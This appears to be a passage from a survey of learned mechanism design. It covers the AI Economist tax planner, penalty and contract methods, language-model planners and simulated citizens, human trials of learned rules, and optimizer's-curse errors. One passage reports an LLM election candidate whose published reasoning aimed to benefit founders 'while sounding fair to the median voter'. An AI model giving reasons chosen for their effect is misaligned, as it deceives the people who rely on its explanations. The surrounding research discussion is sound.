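
### The bilevel problem

The planner's task is to

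maximize W(φ, π) over all rules φ, where π must belong to E(φ)

Here W is the social objective, φ is a set of rules and π is the agents' behaviour. E(φ) contains the behaviours in which every agent does the best it can under φ, which are best responses for a single agent and equilibria for several. The problem is called bilevel because one optimization contains another. Economists call it a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a choice and followers respond.

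Evasion can be one of the agents' options, and the planner scores whatever outcome results. No one has to comply, so this approach differs from methods that require full compliance to be an equilibrium.

### A tax worked by hand

Suppose two workers pay a flat tax t, and the government splits the revenue equally between them. Earning z coins takes effort worth z²/(2k) coins, where k is 20 for one worker and 80 for the other. Each worker treats the payout as fixed and chooses z to maximize

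(1 − t)z − z²/(2k)

The best choice is z = k(1 − t). The workers earn 20 and 80 coins without a tax, and 10 and 40 with a 50% tax.

The planner's objective is to maximize total income multiplied by equality. For two people, let equality be 1 minus the gap between their final incomes as a share of total income. Equality is then 0.4 + 0.6t.

At a tax rate of t, incomes of 20 and 80 shrink to 1 − t times their original size, so the score is 100(1 − t)(0.4 + 0.6t), which peaks at t = 1/6. A planner who assumes that incomes will stay at 20 and 80 expects a score of 100(0.4 + 0.6t), which is highest when the tax is 100%.

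| Tax | Score if incomes stayed the same | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 40 |
| 16.7% | 50 | 41.7 |
| 50% | 70 | 35 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 |

A planner that adjusts the tax each year to the latest incomes keeps raising it until nobody works, because as long as anyone earns anything, a higher tax would improve the score if earnings stayed fixed. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium between planner and workers. The planner does better by anticipating how workers will respond and committing to a tax of 1/6.

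### The AI Economist

The best-known learned planner is the AI Economist, which Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) introduced in a preprint titled *The AI Economist*. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) revised the study under the same main title, and *Science Advances* published it in 2022.

In the revised study, either four agents live on a 25-by-25 grid or ten live on a larger one. They gather wood and stone, trade them for coins and build houses. Building a house takes one unit of each material and earns the builder 10 to 30 coins, depending on skill. Every action takes effort. An agent's satisfaction rises with its coins, though each extra coin adds less, and falls with its total effort.

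A run lasts ten tax years of 100 time steps each. At the start of a year, the planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets. Every rate is a multiple of 5%, so there are about 1.8 billion possible schedules. A rate applies only to the part of an agent's income that falls inside its bracket, and the agents share the revenue equally. The planner can see prices, holdings and past incomes, but not the agents' skills.

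Zheng and colleagues tried two objectives. One is the agents' average satisfaction, with more weight on poorer agents. The other is equality times productivity, where productivity is the agents' total income and

equality = 1 − G × N/(N − 1)

for N agents and a Gini index of G. This product avoids one failure of scoring equality alone. In the invented village, burning everything above 10 coins raises equality from 0.67 to 1, but it cuts the total from 100 coins to 40, so the product falls from 67 to 40.

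### Keeping the learning stable

The planner and the agents all use reinforcement learning, meaning they try actions and repeat the ones that bring more reward. Neural networks choose the actions. The agents share one network, but they can behave differently because it takes each agent's skill and surroundings as inputs.

Learning together is unstable because each side's experience goes out of date when the other side changes. Beginners also waste effort, and high taxes take away what little they earn, so they may learn to do nothing. The planner would then be learning from idle agents. Zheng and colleagues stagger the training to prevent this:

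1. The agents first learn without taxes, while the cost of effort rises gradually. (The study gives the length of this phase as 50 million steps in the text and 25 million in a table.)
2. Taxes begin with a cap of 10%, which rises over 27 million steps.
3. At first, the planner gets a large bonus for entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its choices are. It therefore sets nearly random taxes, and the agents learn to respond to many different schedules.
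4. The bonus shrinks over 50 million steps, and the planner starts to optimize. Training under taxes lasts a billion steps in all.

In the hand-worked case, this means teaching the workers to choose z = k(1 − t) for every t before the planner looks for the best tax. If they adjusted slowly, a higher tax would look better than it is.

### Results against the baselines

Zheng and colleagues compared the planner with no taxes, with a simplified version of the US federal brackets, and with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez:

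tax rate at income z = (1 − g) / (1 − g + a × e)

Here g is the average weight society gives to people earning more than z, where the average for the whole population is 1. The number a is larger when very high incomes are rarer. The elasticity e is the percentage by which income rises when people keep 1% more of each extra coin.

In a one-step economy of 100 agents that fits the formula's assumptions, the planner learned almost the same schedule as the formula. In the world with houses and trade, it did better:

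| Agents | Gain over Saez in weighted satisfaction | Gain over Saez in equality × productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8% | 12% |
| 10 | 2% | 8.6% |

The 2020 preprint reported a 16% gain in the balance of equality and productivity. In the revised study, an economy without taxes always had the highest productivity and the lowest equality. The US-style brackets always did worse than the Saez formula on weighted satisfaction, but often better on the product of equality and productivity. The learned planner had the highest average everywhere, although one of its leads over the US-style brackets wasn't statistically significant.

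Zheng and colleagues tried many elasticities in the Saez formula and used the one that worked best, which was about 3 with four agents. A standard regression estimated the elasticity at about 0.87. With g = 0.4 and a = 1.5, raising the elasticity from 0.87 to 3 lowers the formula's tax rate from 31% to 12%.

But the formula was derived for weighted satisfaction, so beating it on equality times productivity is less impressive. The percentage gains in satisfaction depend on where zero is set, which is arbitrary. A rise from 1.00 to 1.08 is 8%, but adding 1 to everyone's satisfaction would make it a rise from 2.00 to 2.08, or 4%, without changing any agent's behaviour.

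The formula falls short partly because it treats people's responses as independent. In the simulation, a higher tax on incomes between 204 and 510 coins reduced the earnings of the two least skilled agents, who never earned enough to pay it. The tax led the best builder to buy less wood and stone, which lowered the price.

### Moving income between years

With four agents, the learned tax schedule put the highest rates on income between 39 and 160 coins and the lowest rates on the brackets on either side. The agents found a way to exploit this. To simplify, suppose the rate is 50% on income between 39 and 160 coins and 10% on all other income.

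| | Income | Tax | Total tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady work | 160, then 160 | 64.40, then 64.40 | 128.80 |
| Uneven work | 39, then 281 | 3.90, then 76.50 | 80.40 |

An agent that works little in one year and a lot in the next keeps 48 more coins from the same total income. It gains only because the tax rate falls again above 160 coins. If rates rise steadily with income, uneven earnings never lower the total tax, and Zheng and colleagues did not see agents do this under the US-style brackets.

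They stress that the planner scored highest despite this gaming, and the score already reflects any lost revenue. But two agents with equal earnings over two years can pay very different taxes, which many people would call unfair, and neither objective measures this. A legislature could respond by taxing average income over several years, while the planner could only change the rates.

### Whether the planner needs to react

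The AI Economist's planner network can change tax rates every year in response to the economy. In *Large Legislative Models*, Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues (2024) tested whether responding to the economy helps by replacing everything the planner observes with a constant. The planner's performance didn't change, and they conclude that a fixed set of rates can be optimal in this simulated economy.

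The test used only three training runs, and the original network has a memory, which may let it vary the rates by date even without observations. Still, the result suggests that the gain over the Saez formula comes from finding better rates rather than from reacting to events. If so, the task resembles Montes and Sierra's search over norms' numerical parameters, except that the agents must relearn their behaviour for each candidate.

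Simpler methods can do that search. Gasztowtt and colleagues also tried an algorithm that mostly repeats the best rules found so far and occasionally picks others at random. In two of their three test environments, it matched or beat the AI Economist.

### What later methods guarantee

Zheng and colleagues do not prove that their training schedule finds the best rules. Later researchers try to solve the bilevel problem more directly by calculating how the agents' response changes with the rules.

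In the example worked by hand, raising the tax from zero by one percentage point adds 0.6 to the score by narrowing the gap between the workers and subtracts 0.4 because they work less. At t = 1/6 both effects are 0.5, so they cancel out. A planner that follows the combined slope stops at the right tax, while one that accounts for only the first effect continues to 100%.

The second effect is hard to calculate for large models. According to *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the standard method requires inverting a matrix of second derivatives, which is often impractical at every step. For an agent with a million adjustable numbers, that matrix would have a trillion entries. Another method, MetaGrad, traces the effect of the rules through the agents' learning steps. It did not converge in any of Gasztowtt and colleagues' three environments, although they allowed it only one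 round of agent training per rule change because more would have taken too much computation.

A penalty avoids the matrix. The planner chooses the rules and a predicted behaviour together, and loses points if the agents could do better for themselves than the prediction:

maximize W(φ, π) − λ × (the agents' best possible payoff − their payoff from π)

For the two workers, a penalty weight λ of 10 gives a tax of 14.5%, and a weight of 100 gives 16.5%, close to the correct 16.7%. With a small λ, the planner relies on work the workers wouldn't do.

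*Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (2024) tests a penalty method of this kind on randomly generated games between two opponents. The penalty method and a method like MetaGrad both found incentives under which the players reached an approximate equilibrium, but the equilibrium reached with the penalty method was better for the designer.

*Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* also avoids the matrix and proves that its method converges if the agents' behaviour takes one of two simple mathematical forms. Agents controlled by large neural networks, like those in the AI Economist, do not seem to meet this condition. Convergence usually means only that small changes to the rules no longer help, so a very different set of rules could still be better.

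The 2026 method allows for ties between an agent's best responses, which can matter a great deal. Under the toughest enforcement in Montes and Sierra's tax society, for example, agents may be indifferent between paying and evading, and a planner that assumes they break ties in its favor would expect everyone to pay.

### Contracts and threats

A planner that can't observe what agents do may be able to pay them for results. In an example from *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent chooses between an action that costs it 0.8 and succeeds 90% of the time and a free action that succeeds 10% of the time. Success is worth 14/9 (about 1.56) to the planner.

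If the planner pays b for success, the agent makes the effort when 0.9b − 0.8 is at least 0.1b, so b must be at least 1. Paying 1 leaves the planner with an average of 0.50, compared with 0.16 if it pays nothing. The agent gains 0.1 on average.

That paper looks for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the planner's contract is the best one at every stage, whatever has happened before. This rules out threats that the planner would later prefer not to carry out. *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat* (2024) instead lets the planner commit to its whole plan in advance, and argues that threats can then give it a better outcome.

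If the agent in the same example faces the choice twice, the planner can announce that it will offer no payment in the second round unless the first succeeds. Success in the first round is then worth an extra 0.1 to the agent, so a first payment of 0.9 is enough. The planner's average total rises from 1.00 to 1.06, even though it has to carry out the threat 10% of the time.

Whether a planner should assume full commitment depends on the authority that sets the norms. A legislature that often grants tax amnesties can't credibly threaten evaders with penalties, so a planner that assumes full commitment would overestimate how well those penalties work.

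### Language models as planners

Gasztowtt and colleagues also replaced the learned planner with a language model. They describe the situation to the model in words and ask it for a set of rules. Agents then learn to respond to these rules, and the model is given the score before it proposes the next set.

In each of three test environments, the planner sets taxes or rewards, and its score depends on how well the agents do. In Harvest, seven agents pick apples, which grow back only if enough are left. In Clean Up, seven agents pick apples, but at least one must stop to clean a river. In Escape Room, two of five agents must take a loss to open a door for the others.

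| Planner | Harvest | Clean Up | Escape Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 46.4 (36,000 steps) | 35.6 (90,000) | 25.3 (32) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 44.4 (51,000) | 39.2 (89,000) | 24.4 (34) |
| AI Economist | 44.7 (984,000) | 43.9 (2,465,000) | 23.5 (5,050) |

The numbers in brackets are the steps each planner took to settle on its rules, counting only the steps used to score them. The language models took far fewer steps, but in Clean Up they settled on worse rules. Gasztowtt and colleagues report that the language models tended to avoid extreme incentives, especially when the reason for using them wasn't obvious. Gemini set the reward for cleaning at about 2, while the AI Economist set it at about 2.75.

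The models also did worse without a description of the environment, so part of their advantage comes from prior knowledge. Relying on prior assumptions saves time when they are right, but if they are wrong, the planner may never try the rules that would reveal the mistake.

### Simulated citizens

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses language models for the citizens as well. Its main experiments have 100 workers, all played by the small model Llama-3.1-8B. Each worker has a short written biography and a skill level drawn from US census data, and chooses how many hours to work. The planner adjusts the rates of the seven US tax brackets by up to 20 percentage points at a time.

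The workers needed time to respond. When tax years were 8 steps long, the planner reached 62% of the best known welfare. With 128 steps it reached 90%, and longer years brought no further gain.

The planner did worse than the Saez solution in Karten and colleagues' results, although their abstract says it did better. With seven brackets, the planner's tax schedule raised welfare by 93% compared with actual US rates, while the schedule they label Saez raised it by 114%. They found the Saez schedule by trying variations on the planner's, so the planner had missed a better schedule close to its own. The Saez schedule also did better in a simpler test with three brackets. The percentages mean little, because this welfare measure, too, has no natural zero.

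The seven-bracket score also depends on attitudes that the researchers wrote into the biographies. A language model judges whether each worker is satisfied with the taxes, and dissatisfaction lowers the worker's welfare. One biography describes an entrepreneur who feels that higher taxes are a punishment for success, so a planner that lowers this worker's taxes gets credit for satisfying that scripted opinion.

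In another experiment, workers elected the planner. Voting didn't protect the minority in a society of three, where two workers kept electing each other and the third ended up about 25% worse off. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every tax year, and welfare rose and fell with the quality of the winner's policy.

Both studies used small models that newer ones have overtaken, so they are weak evidence of how well a current model would plan.

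### Whether the learned rules serve the values

A learned planner can find rules that nobody thought of, but it doesn't learn what a society values, because the designer writes the objective. In the hand-worked case, equality times total income happens to equal twice the poorer worker's final income. If the designer instead scored that worker's income minus the cost of effort, the best tax would rise from 16.7% to 37.5%, even though the workers would respond to taxes in the same way. The two objectives also led to different tax schedules in Zheng and colleagues' world with ten agents.

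One reply is that elected officials should choose the objective, and the planner can show them what each choice leads to. This seems right, provided that officials can compare several objectives and that the simulation includes the responses that matter. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the AI Economist's ranking of tax schedules depends on the welfare function and on the assumption that people don't respond in ways the model leaves out. The AI Economist's agents can't emigrate or hide income, for example. *Hierarchical Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (2026) adds some missing choices by letting households decide how much to save and letting the government tax consumption and assets. Each addition makes the simulation more realistic but gives households and the government more to learn.

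The planner also judges rules only by the equilibrium that its agents happen to reach. Some rules have several equilibria. For example, universal payment and universal evasion can both be stable under the same rules. Agents who learned to pay under an earlier schedule may keep paying, and the planner would then rate the rules highly even if a real population was already evading.

Zheng and colleagues repeated the training five or ten times for each setting, with different random numbers. But every run started with agents who had learned in a world without taxes, so the runs may all have ended in the same kind of equilibrium. Starting some runs from bad habits, such as widespread evasion, would be a stronger test.

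### Rules that people can read

Zheng and colleagues admit that they can't give an intuitive explanation of their tax schedules. A court or legislature would want to know why middle incomes face the highest rates, and the answer that this schedule scored highest in a simulation is only as reliable as the simulation. A neural network that resets the rates every year is even harder to defend, because nobody can say in advance what rates it will set.

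If the planner doesn't need to react to the economy, the government can easily solve part of this problem by publishing one fixed schedule and discarding the network. The designer can also change one rate at a time and report who gains and who loses, which gives people something specific to dispute. Zheng, Trott and their co-authors worked on interpretable policies in *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), which calls its results a proof of concept and doesn't endorse using them for real policy.

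Karten and colleagues suggest that language models help because they state their reasons, though a stated reason may be chosen for its effect. In their elections, one candidate wrote in its published reasoning that its plan would benefit founders "while sounding fair to the median voter".

Another answer is to let the planner choose only among readable rules. *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated hospital. Each candidate is a short program that sets things like bonuses and capacity, and an inspector can check every line. A language model improves the program by editing its code.

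The hospital simulation also shows why a planner has to consider all the ways agents can respond. Doctors in the simulation can exaggerate how ill a patient is to get a higher payment, which is called up-coding. More frequent audits reduced up-coding, but the share of easy patients whom doctors selected more than doubled. A planner that tracked only billing would have counted the audits as a success.

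Wang and colleagues then searched for rules that balance money and reputation, with penalties for harmful behaviour.

| Rules | Up-coding rate | Patients rejected | Hospital funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit-seeking baseline | 0.758 | 6.8% | 7,288 |
| Best rules in the starting library | 0 | 5.8% | 5,446 |
| Rules after the search | 0 | 3.3% | 5,481 |

The paper credits the searched program with eliminating up-coding, but the best rules in the starting library had already eliminated it. The search mainly reduced rejections, and average waiting rose slightly. The search didn't find rules of this kind when it started from a neutral library. When the objective was profit alone, it raised up-coding to 0.807, and being able to read the code didn't prevent this.

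The test also has a flaw that affects the main result. The simulated doctors follow fixed formulas instead of working out their best response, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge. But the search could edit some of the numbers in those formulas, including how strongly the hospital's coders respond to the chance of a higher payment. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more honest staff rather than better rules. A hospital can't rewrite its staff's motives, so a fair test would let the search edit only the rules.

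## Whether rules optimized on simulated agents work on people

The case for adopting a rule that a planner learned in simulation rests on a short inference:

1. The rule scores best among simulated agents.
2. Simulated agents respond to rules as people do.
3. So the rule will score well among people.

The second premise is slightly stronger than the designer needs. If simulated agents worked 10% more than people under every rule, the best rule might still rank first. But when the rule changes, the agents' behaviour has to change as people's would. In the earlier example of two workers, a planner that treated their incomes as fixed raised the tax until nobody worked. A designer would make the same mistake with simulated agents that match people at today's tax rate but don't respond to a higher one.

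Several groups have tested the premise by having people play under rules that a planner learned in simulation.

### The AI Economist's trials

In the 2020 preprint on the AI Economist, Zheng and colleagues recruited US workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The workers played a browser version of the same house-building world in groups of four, under four tax systems in random order: no taxes, the US federal rates, the Saez formula and the AI Economist's schedule. Each five-minute game had ten tax years of 30 seconds each. Participants earned an average of $11.26 for about half an hour, including a bonus that rose with their income in the game and fell with their effort.

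Zheng and colleagues used one fixed tax schedule from the simulations in these games, instead of letting the planner network set taxes during play. The schedule, which they call "Camelback", has the high rates on middle incomes that the planner had learned. They did no retraining, but they divided the income thresholds by three because people produced less than the simulated agents. They also switched off trading because none of the trading interfaces they tried was usable.

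In 51 games with 58 people, Camelback did about as well as the Saez formula on equality times productivity, and only its lead over no taxes was statistically significant. In a second batch of 60 games with 51 people, Camelback beat all three alternatives on satisfaction weighted towards poorer players.

These results are weaker than they look. Zheng and colleagues dropped 14 of their 125 games because total income was below 1,000 coins, which they took as a sign of connection trouble or idle players. But income is part of the score, so this exclusion could have removed the worst games under a tax that discouraged work. In the first batch, they also analysed each participant separately, although everyone in a game shares the same equality and productivity.

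Some people also blocked others from reaching resources or trapped them in corners, which the simulated agents did not learn to do. The games with people had no trading, so they could not test one of the main effects in the simulation, where taxing the best builder also hurt the agents who sold to it. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review of learned rules, calls the human results "somewhat equivocal". That seems fair, because the schedule did not fail when people used it, but this is little evidence that the agents respond to taxes as people do.

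### Training on imitations of people

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, built their simulated agents from human data. In their investment game, one of four players receives 10 coins each round. The other three each receive the same smaller amount, except in the equal version, where they also receive 10. Each player decides how many coins to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule divides it among the players.

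They compared the learned rule with three simple ones. The strict egalitarian rule pays everyone the same. The libertarian rule returns each player's own contribution plus the growth. The liberal egalitarian rule pays players in proportion to the fraction of their coins they contributed, so giving 4 coins out of 4 counts as much as giving 10 out of 10.

The next table shows why none of these is an easy answer. It lists how many coins the rich player and each poorer player have after one round, when the poorer players start with 4 coins and contribute all of them.

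| Rule | Rich player contributes everything | Rich player contributes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 8.8 and 8.8 | 14.8 and 4.8 |
| Libertarian | 16 and 6.4 | 10 and 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 8.8 and 8.8 | 10 and 6.4 |

Only the libertarian rule gives the rich player a reason to contribute, and it leaves the others far behind.

Koster and colleagues looked for a better rule in four steps:

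1. They recorded about 4,000 people playing versions of the game.
2. They trained neural networks, called virtual players, to predict what a person would contribute next.
3. A planner learned to divide the fund so as to win the most votes from virtual players against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had beaten the other simple rules in simulated elections.
4. New groups of people played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival, then voted for the one they wanted to play again.

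They used the new data to improve the virtual players and repeated the process.

The learned rule won 66.2% of the vote against the strict egalitarian rule and 60.8% against the libertarian one. Against the liberal egalitarian rule, the study reports 54.5% (951 of 1,744 votes). However, its breakdown by starting coins adds up to 1,768 voters, which matches its total number of participants and makes the share 53.8%.

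That breakdown also shows how well the virtual players predicted real votes in the closest contest:

| Coins each round | Real vote for the learned rule | Virtual players' vote |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 2, 2 | 43.5% | 51.3% |
| 10, 4, 4, 4 | 51.8% | 51.0% |
| 10, 6, 6, 6 | 58.2% | 51.6% |
| 10, 8, 8, 8 | 51.1% | 51.5% |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 64.5% | 51.9% |

Across three rivals and five sets of starting coins, the virtual players correctly predicted the winner in 14 of 15 contests. But against one rival, they predicted nearly the same narrow win for the learned rule with every set of coins, while the real vote ranged from a clear loss to a clear win. Koster and colleagues combine the two most unequal conditions, get a 47.4% vote share for the learned rule, and conclude that there was no reliable difference. Combining them hides that the learned rule did worst where inequality was greatest.

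### Whether human data made a difference

In the most useful experiment for the second premise, Koster and colleagues changed only the simulated agents. They trained another planner on "rational" players, who adjust their contributions to increase their own immediate return. In a new vote among 736 people, 57.2% preferred the rule trained on imitations of people to the rule trained on rational players.

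When players started with unequal coins, the planner optimized on simulated rational players paid the three poorer players and neglected the rich one. In games with real people, the rich player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off. When players started with equal coins, this planner's rule did about as well as the one based on human data. The choice of simulated agents can therefore change which rule looks best, though the comparison included only one model of self-interest. Agents that thought several rounds ahead might have led to a better rule.

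Koster and colleagues gave the planner no memory, so its rule is fairly easy to describe. It roughly follows the liberal egalitarian rule but pays almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half their coins.

The planner's rule also beat human referees, with 63.3% of the vote. The referees were 61 former players who had practised for up to an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won. They tended to reward the poorer players too little for generous contributions. The comparison is a weak test of a rule meant to inform policy, because the referees had practised on only a few games and the planner had trained on millions.

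### Votes as the target

Koster and colleagues argue that optimizing for votes spares researchers from choosing an objective themselves, which might reflect their own biases. This is an advantage over a value function such as 1 − 2G, which doesn't require the approval of anyone in the simulated society.

But the planner still maximized a formula. A virtual player votes for rule A over rule B with probability

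1 / (1 + e^(−1.4d))

where d is the player's total payout under A minus that under B, with both divided by the player's starting coins. One more coin raises d by 0.5 for a player who starts with 2 coins and by 0.1 for a player who starts with 10. When both are undecided, the coin therefore gains five times as much support from the poorer player. Koster and colleagues chose this formula because relative payouts predicted votes best in their pilot studies, so it has better support than a weight that a designer makes up. But in two of the later contests, real votes also depended on absolute payouts, which the formula ignores.

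Winning votes also doesn't show that people thought the rule was fair. The best predictor of a vote was which rule the voter expected to be better for them, although answers about fairness and cooperation mattered too.

A further difficulty is that a rule wins votes only against a particular rival. Suppose three people vote on how to divide 12 coins, and each wants as many as possible:

- A 5, 7, 0 split beats 4, 4, 4, because the first two people gain.
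- A 0, 9, 3 split beats 5, 7, 0, because the last two gain.
- A 4, 4, 4 split beats 0, 9, 3, because the first and third gain.

No split beats both of the others, so there is no single rule that people prefer in this case. Koster and colleagues found no such cycle among their simple rules, but a real tax code might have one because many groups compete for the same money.

*HCMD-zero* (2022) does not require researchers to choose a rival rule. People play under two copies of a random rule and vote for the one they prefer. Because the copies make somewhat different random choices, the votes indicate which choices people like. The planner then trains on simulated players that imitate these people, and a new group plays under the resulting rule. According to Tacchetti and colleagues, about seven rounds produced a rule more popular than strong rules designed by people.

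### Majorities and minorities

A planner optimized to win majority support may do so at the expense of everyone else. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this risk of a "tyranny of the majority" but say it is less acute for redistribution, because poorer people usually outnumber richer ones. They also say a designer could add constraints that protect minorities, as laws often do. They present the method as a way to discover policies, with elected officials still deciding which to adopt.

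The first reply helps only if the minority is rich. Even in the game, the rich player was protected mainly by being able to stop contributing. The planner trained on rational players neglected that player, and its rule lost the vote. A minority with nothing to withhold would lack that protection. For example, the learned rule pays almost nothing to people who contribute little. Players in the game always choose how much to contribute, but a disabled resident may be unable to contribute more.

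Adding constraints is a better answer. However, someone then has to decide which minorities to protect and how much, so the designer's judgement returns.

Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, object to calling this method democratic. They argue that democracy also requires political leadership, organizations that represent different groups, and deliberation in which people may change their minds. A planner that adds up existing preferences leaves no room for that. Tacchetti and colleagues, who include several of the method's inventors, accept that learning from votes gives "only a limited version of democracy". The objection undermines the idea that winning the players' votes gives a rule the authority of a law, but it doesn't show that the rule is bad for them.

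### Sustaining a common resource

*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) again uses an objective chosen by the designer, the total number of coins that players keep. In each round, a rule divides a pool of up to 200 coins among four players. Each player decides how many coins to return to the pool, and returned coins grow by 40%. If players keep too much, the pool runs out and the game ends.

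An equal rule gives everyone the same amount. A proportional rule gives more to players who returned more in the previous round, and a mixed rule averages the two. The planner again trained on imitations of people. In the first experiment, 640 new participants played for up to 40 rounds, with 40 groups under each rule.

| Rule | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Games that lasted with all four players |
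|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% |
| Learned | 65% | 55% |

The learned rule earned players about 150% more than the proportional rule, the best of the others, and reduced the Gini index from just under 0.4 to just over 0.2. Under the proportional rule, a player who returns nothing receives nothing from then on. The learned rule typically excluded such players for one to five rounds and then made them a generous offer.

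The virtual players predicted these results closely. The study's 2024 preprint, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, describes a harder test. The researchers designed a simple rule that imitates the learned one by mixing equal and proportional shares. The weight on equal shares is

w = (R / 200)²²

where R is the number of coins in the pool. With a full pool, everyone gets the same. At 190 coins, 32% of the pool goes out in equal shares, and at 180 only 10%. The virtual players had never seen data from this rule, yet they correctly predicted that it would do about as well as the learned one. This is the best evidence so far for the second premise, although both rules belong to the same small game.

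The researchers then retrained the planner on more human data. It produced higher earnings than the simple rule but also more inequality, and players clearly preferred the simple rule, which they called fairer and easier to understand. The planner therefore met its own objective, but its rule would probably have lost a vote against the simple one. Players may have preferred the simple rule partly because they could read an explanation of it in the instructions.

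In another experiment, people played three games in a row. Earnings rose from game to game under the retrained planner and fell under the proportional rule, so the planner's advantage did not depend on players being new to it.

### What imitation can miss

Tacchetti and colleagues describe a paradox in this approach: the planner needs a good model of how people will respond to a new rule, but people can only show this once the rule exists. Repeating the cycle of training and testing helps, as in *HCMD-zero*, but each round needs new participants.

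Agents trained to imitate people can also fail to reproduce sudden changes in a whole group's behaviour. Tacchetti and colleagues give the example of telephones, which spread quickly once enough people had one. Tax evasion may spread in a similar way, and it would be hard to predict when most people would stop paying using data from a society where nearly everyone pays.

People may also try to influence the planner if they know it learns from them. A player who stands to earn only a few pounds has little reason to do this, but high earners in a tax trial could deliberately work less so that the planner learns that high taxes discourage work.

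### Language models as substitutes for people

Collecting thousands of human games for every proposed law would be slow and expensive. Language models might be able to stand in for the players, since they are trained on human writing and can be put in any situation researchers can describe.

The evidence is mixed. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reviews studies of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the other player refuses. Language models tend to reject low offers, as people do, unless instructed to be purely rational. How closely they match people depends on the model and the prompt.

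Small changes in a prompt's wording can affect how closely simulated agents match people. *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* (2025) describes earlier work in which simulated results came closer to human ones when the prompt stated how much participants would be paid and didn't tell them to maximize profit. This is a serious problem for a planner, because people are unlikely to accept tax rates that depend on how a researcher phrased a prompt.

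Simulated agents depart from human behaviour in different directions. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) reports that when language models differ from people, they tend to be more cooperative and altruistic. It also warns that they may be too rational to reproduce the anomalies of human markets. But *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models became free riders in public goods games, and another in which cooperation differed between providers and between generations of models. A designer therefore can't apply one standard correction for excess cooperation.

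That paper's title suggests another possible weakness. A static level-k player always reasons the same number of steps about what others will do. In Koster and colleagues' investment game, people contributed less over time under the strict egalitarian rule. If simulated citizens didn't reduce their contributions in the same way, the rule would look better than it is.

Many of these studies are also hard to replicate if other researchers cannot rerun the large commercial models they use, which may be the case. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) therefore compares human data with the behaviour of open-source models that run on local computers. Even if the models matched people well in such a game, a planner could not rely on them unless they also changed their behaviour correctly when the payoffs changed.

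### From games to laws

A result from one game may not hold in a similar one. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) tested a single rule, which lets players punish each other, in 360 versions of a public goods game with 7,100 people. Punishment consistently increased contributions, but its effect on payoffs ranged from a 43% gain to a 44% loss, depending on features such as the game's length and whether players could communicate. Koster and colleagues varied the starting coins in their investment game but always used four players and 60% growth, so their winning rule could lose in a different version.

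Laws also differ from these games in ways that testing more versions of the games would not fix. Participants in the investment game earned at most £8 for about half an hour of play. They received their starting coins by chance, and people may object more to redistribution of money they have worked for. Nobody in these games could emigrate, hire an accountant, lobby for an exemption or lie about their income. A tax year of 30 seconds also leaves no time to change careers, and career changes may be one of the largest effects of a real tax.

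The games give stronger evidence that a rule is bad than that it is good. When the rich player stopped contributing under the rule trained on rational players, the designers learned that their model of self-interest was wrong for that game. If a government's proposed rule failed in this way, the government would have good reason to re-examine it before trying it on taxpayers. Success in a game is weaker evidence, because people under a real law have more to gain from getting around it and years to find a way.

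## When optimization exploits the proxy or the simulator

An optimizer picks the norm system with the highest score, so anything that makes some scores too high also makes those norm systems more likely to win. The winning score can mislead the designer in three ways:

- Selection error: the winner was lucky in its simulated runs, and its true average in the simulator is lower.
- Proxy error: the simulated society really does earn the score, but it isn't what people meant by the value.
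- Simulator error: people would like the simulated society, but the rules would not produce it in the real one.

Together these account for the whole gap between the reported score and the real value of the rules:

reported score − real value = (reported score − true average in the simulator) + (true average in the simulator − average in the real society) + (average in the real society − real value)

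Both averages use the designer's value function. "Real value" is the grade people would give the real outcome on the same scale. The bracketed terms are, in order, the selection, simulator and proxy errors, each of which has its own test.

| Error | Test | Sign of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Run the chosen norms again in the same simulator with new random numbers | The score falls |
| Proxy | Show people simulated outcomes without the scores | They prefer outcomes that scored lower |
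| Simulator | Score the same norms in a separately built simulator, or in a trial with people | The score falls, although new runs in the original simulator confirmed it |

### Picking the luckiest estimate

Even if every estimate is unbiased, the highest one is usually too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gives the example of three options that are all worth 0, with normally distributed estimates that have a standard error of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. With 30 such options, the average disappointment is about 2.

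In Montes and Sierra's tax society, grades run from -1 to 1, so the standard deviation between runs can't exceed 1. An average over 500 runs therefore has a standard error of at most 1/√500, or 0.045. A search that lasts all 500 generations compares up to 50,000 of these averages. If every candidate were equally good and the errors were independent and normal, the highest average would be about 4.2 standard errors too high, or up to 0.19.

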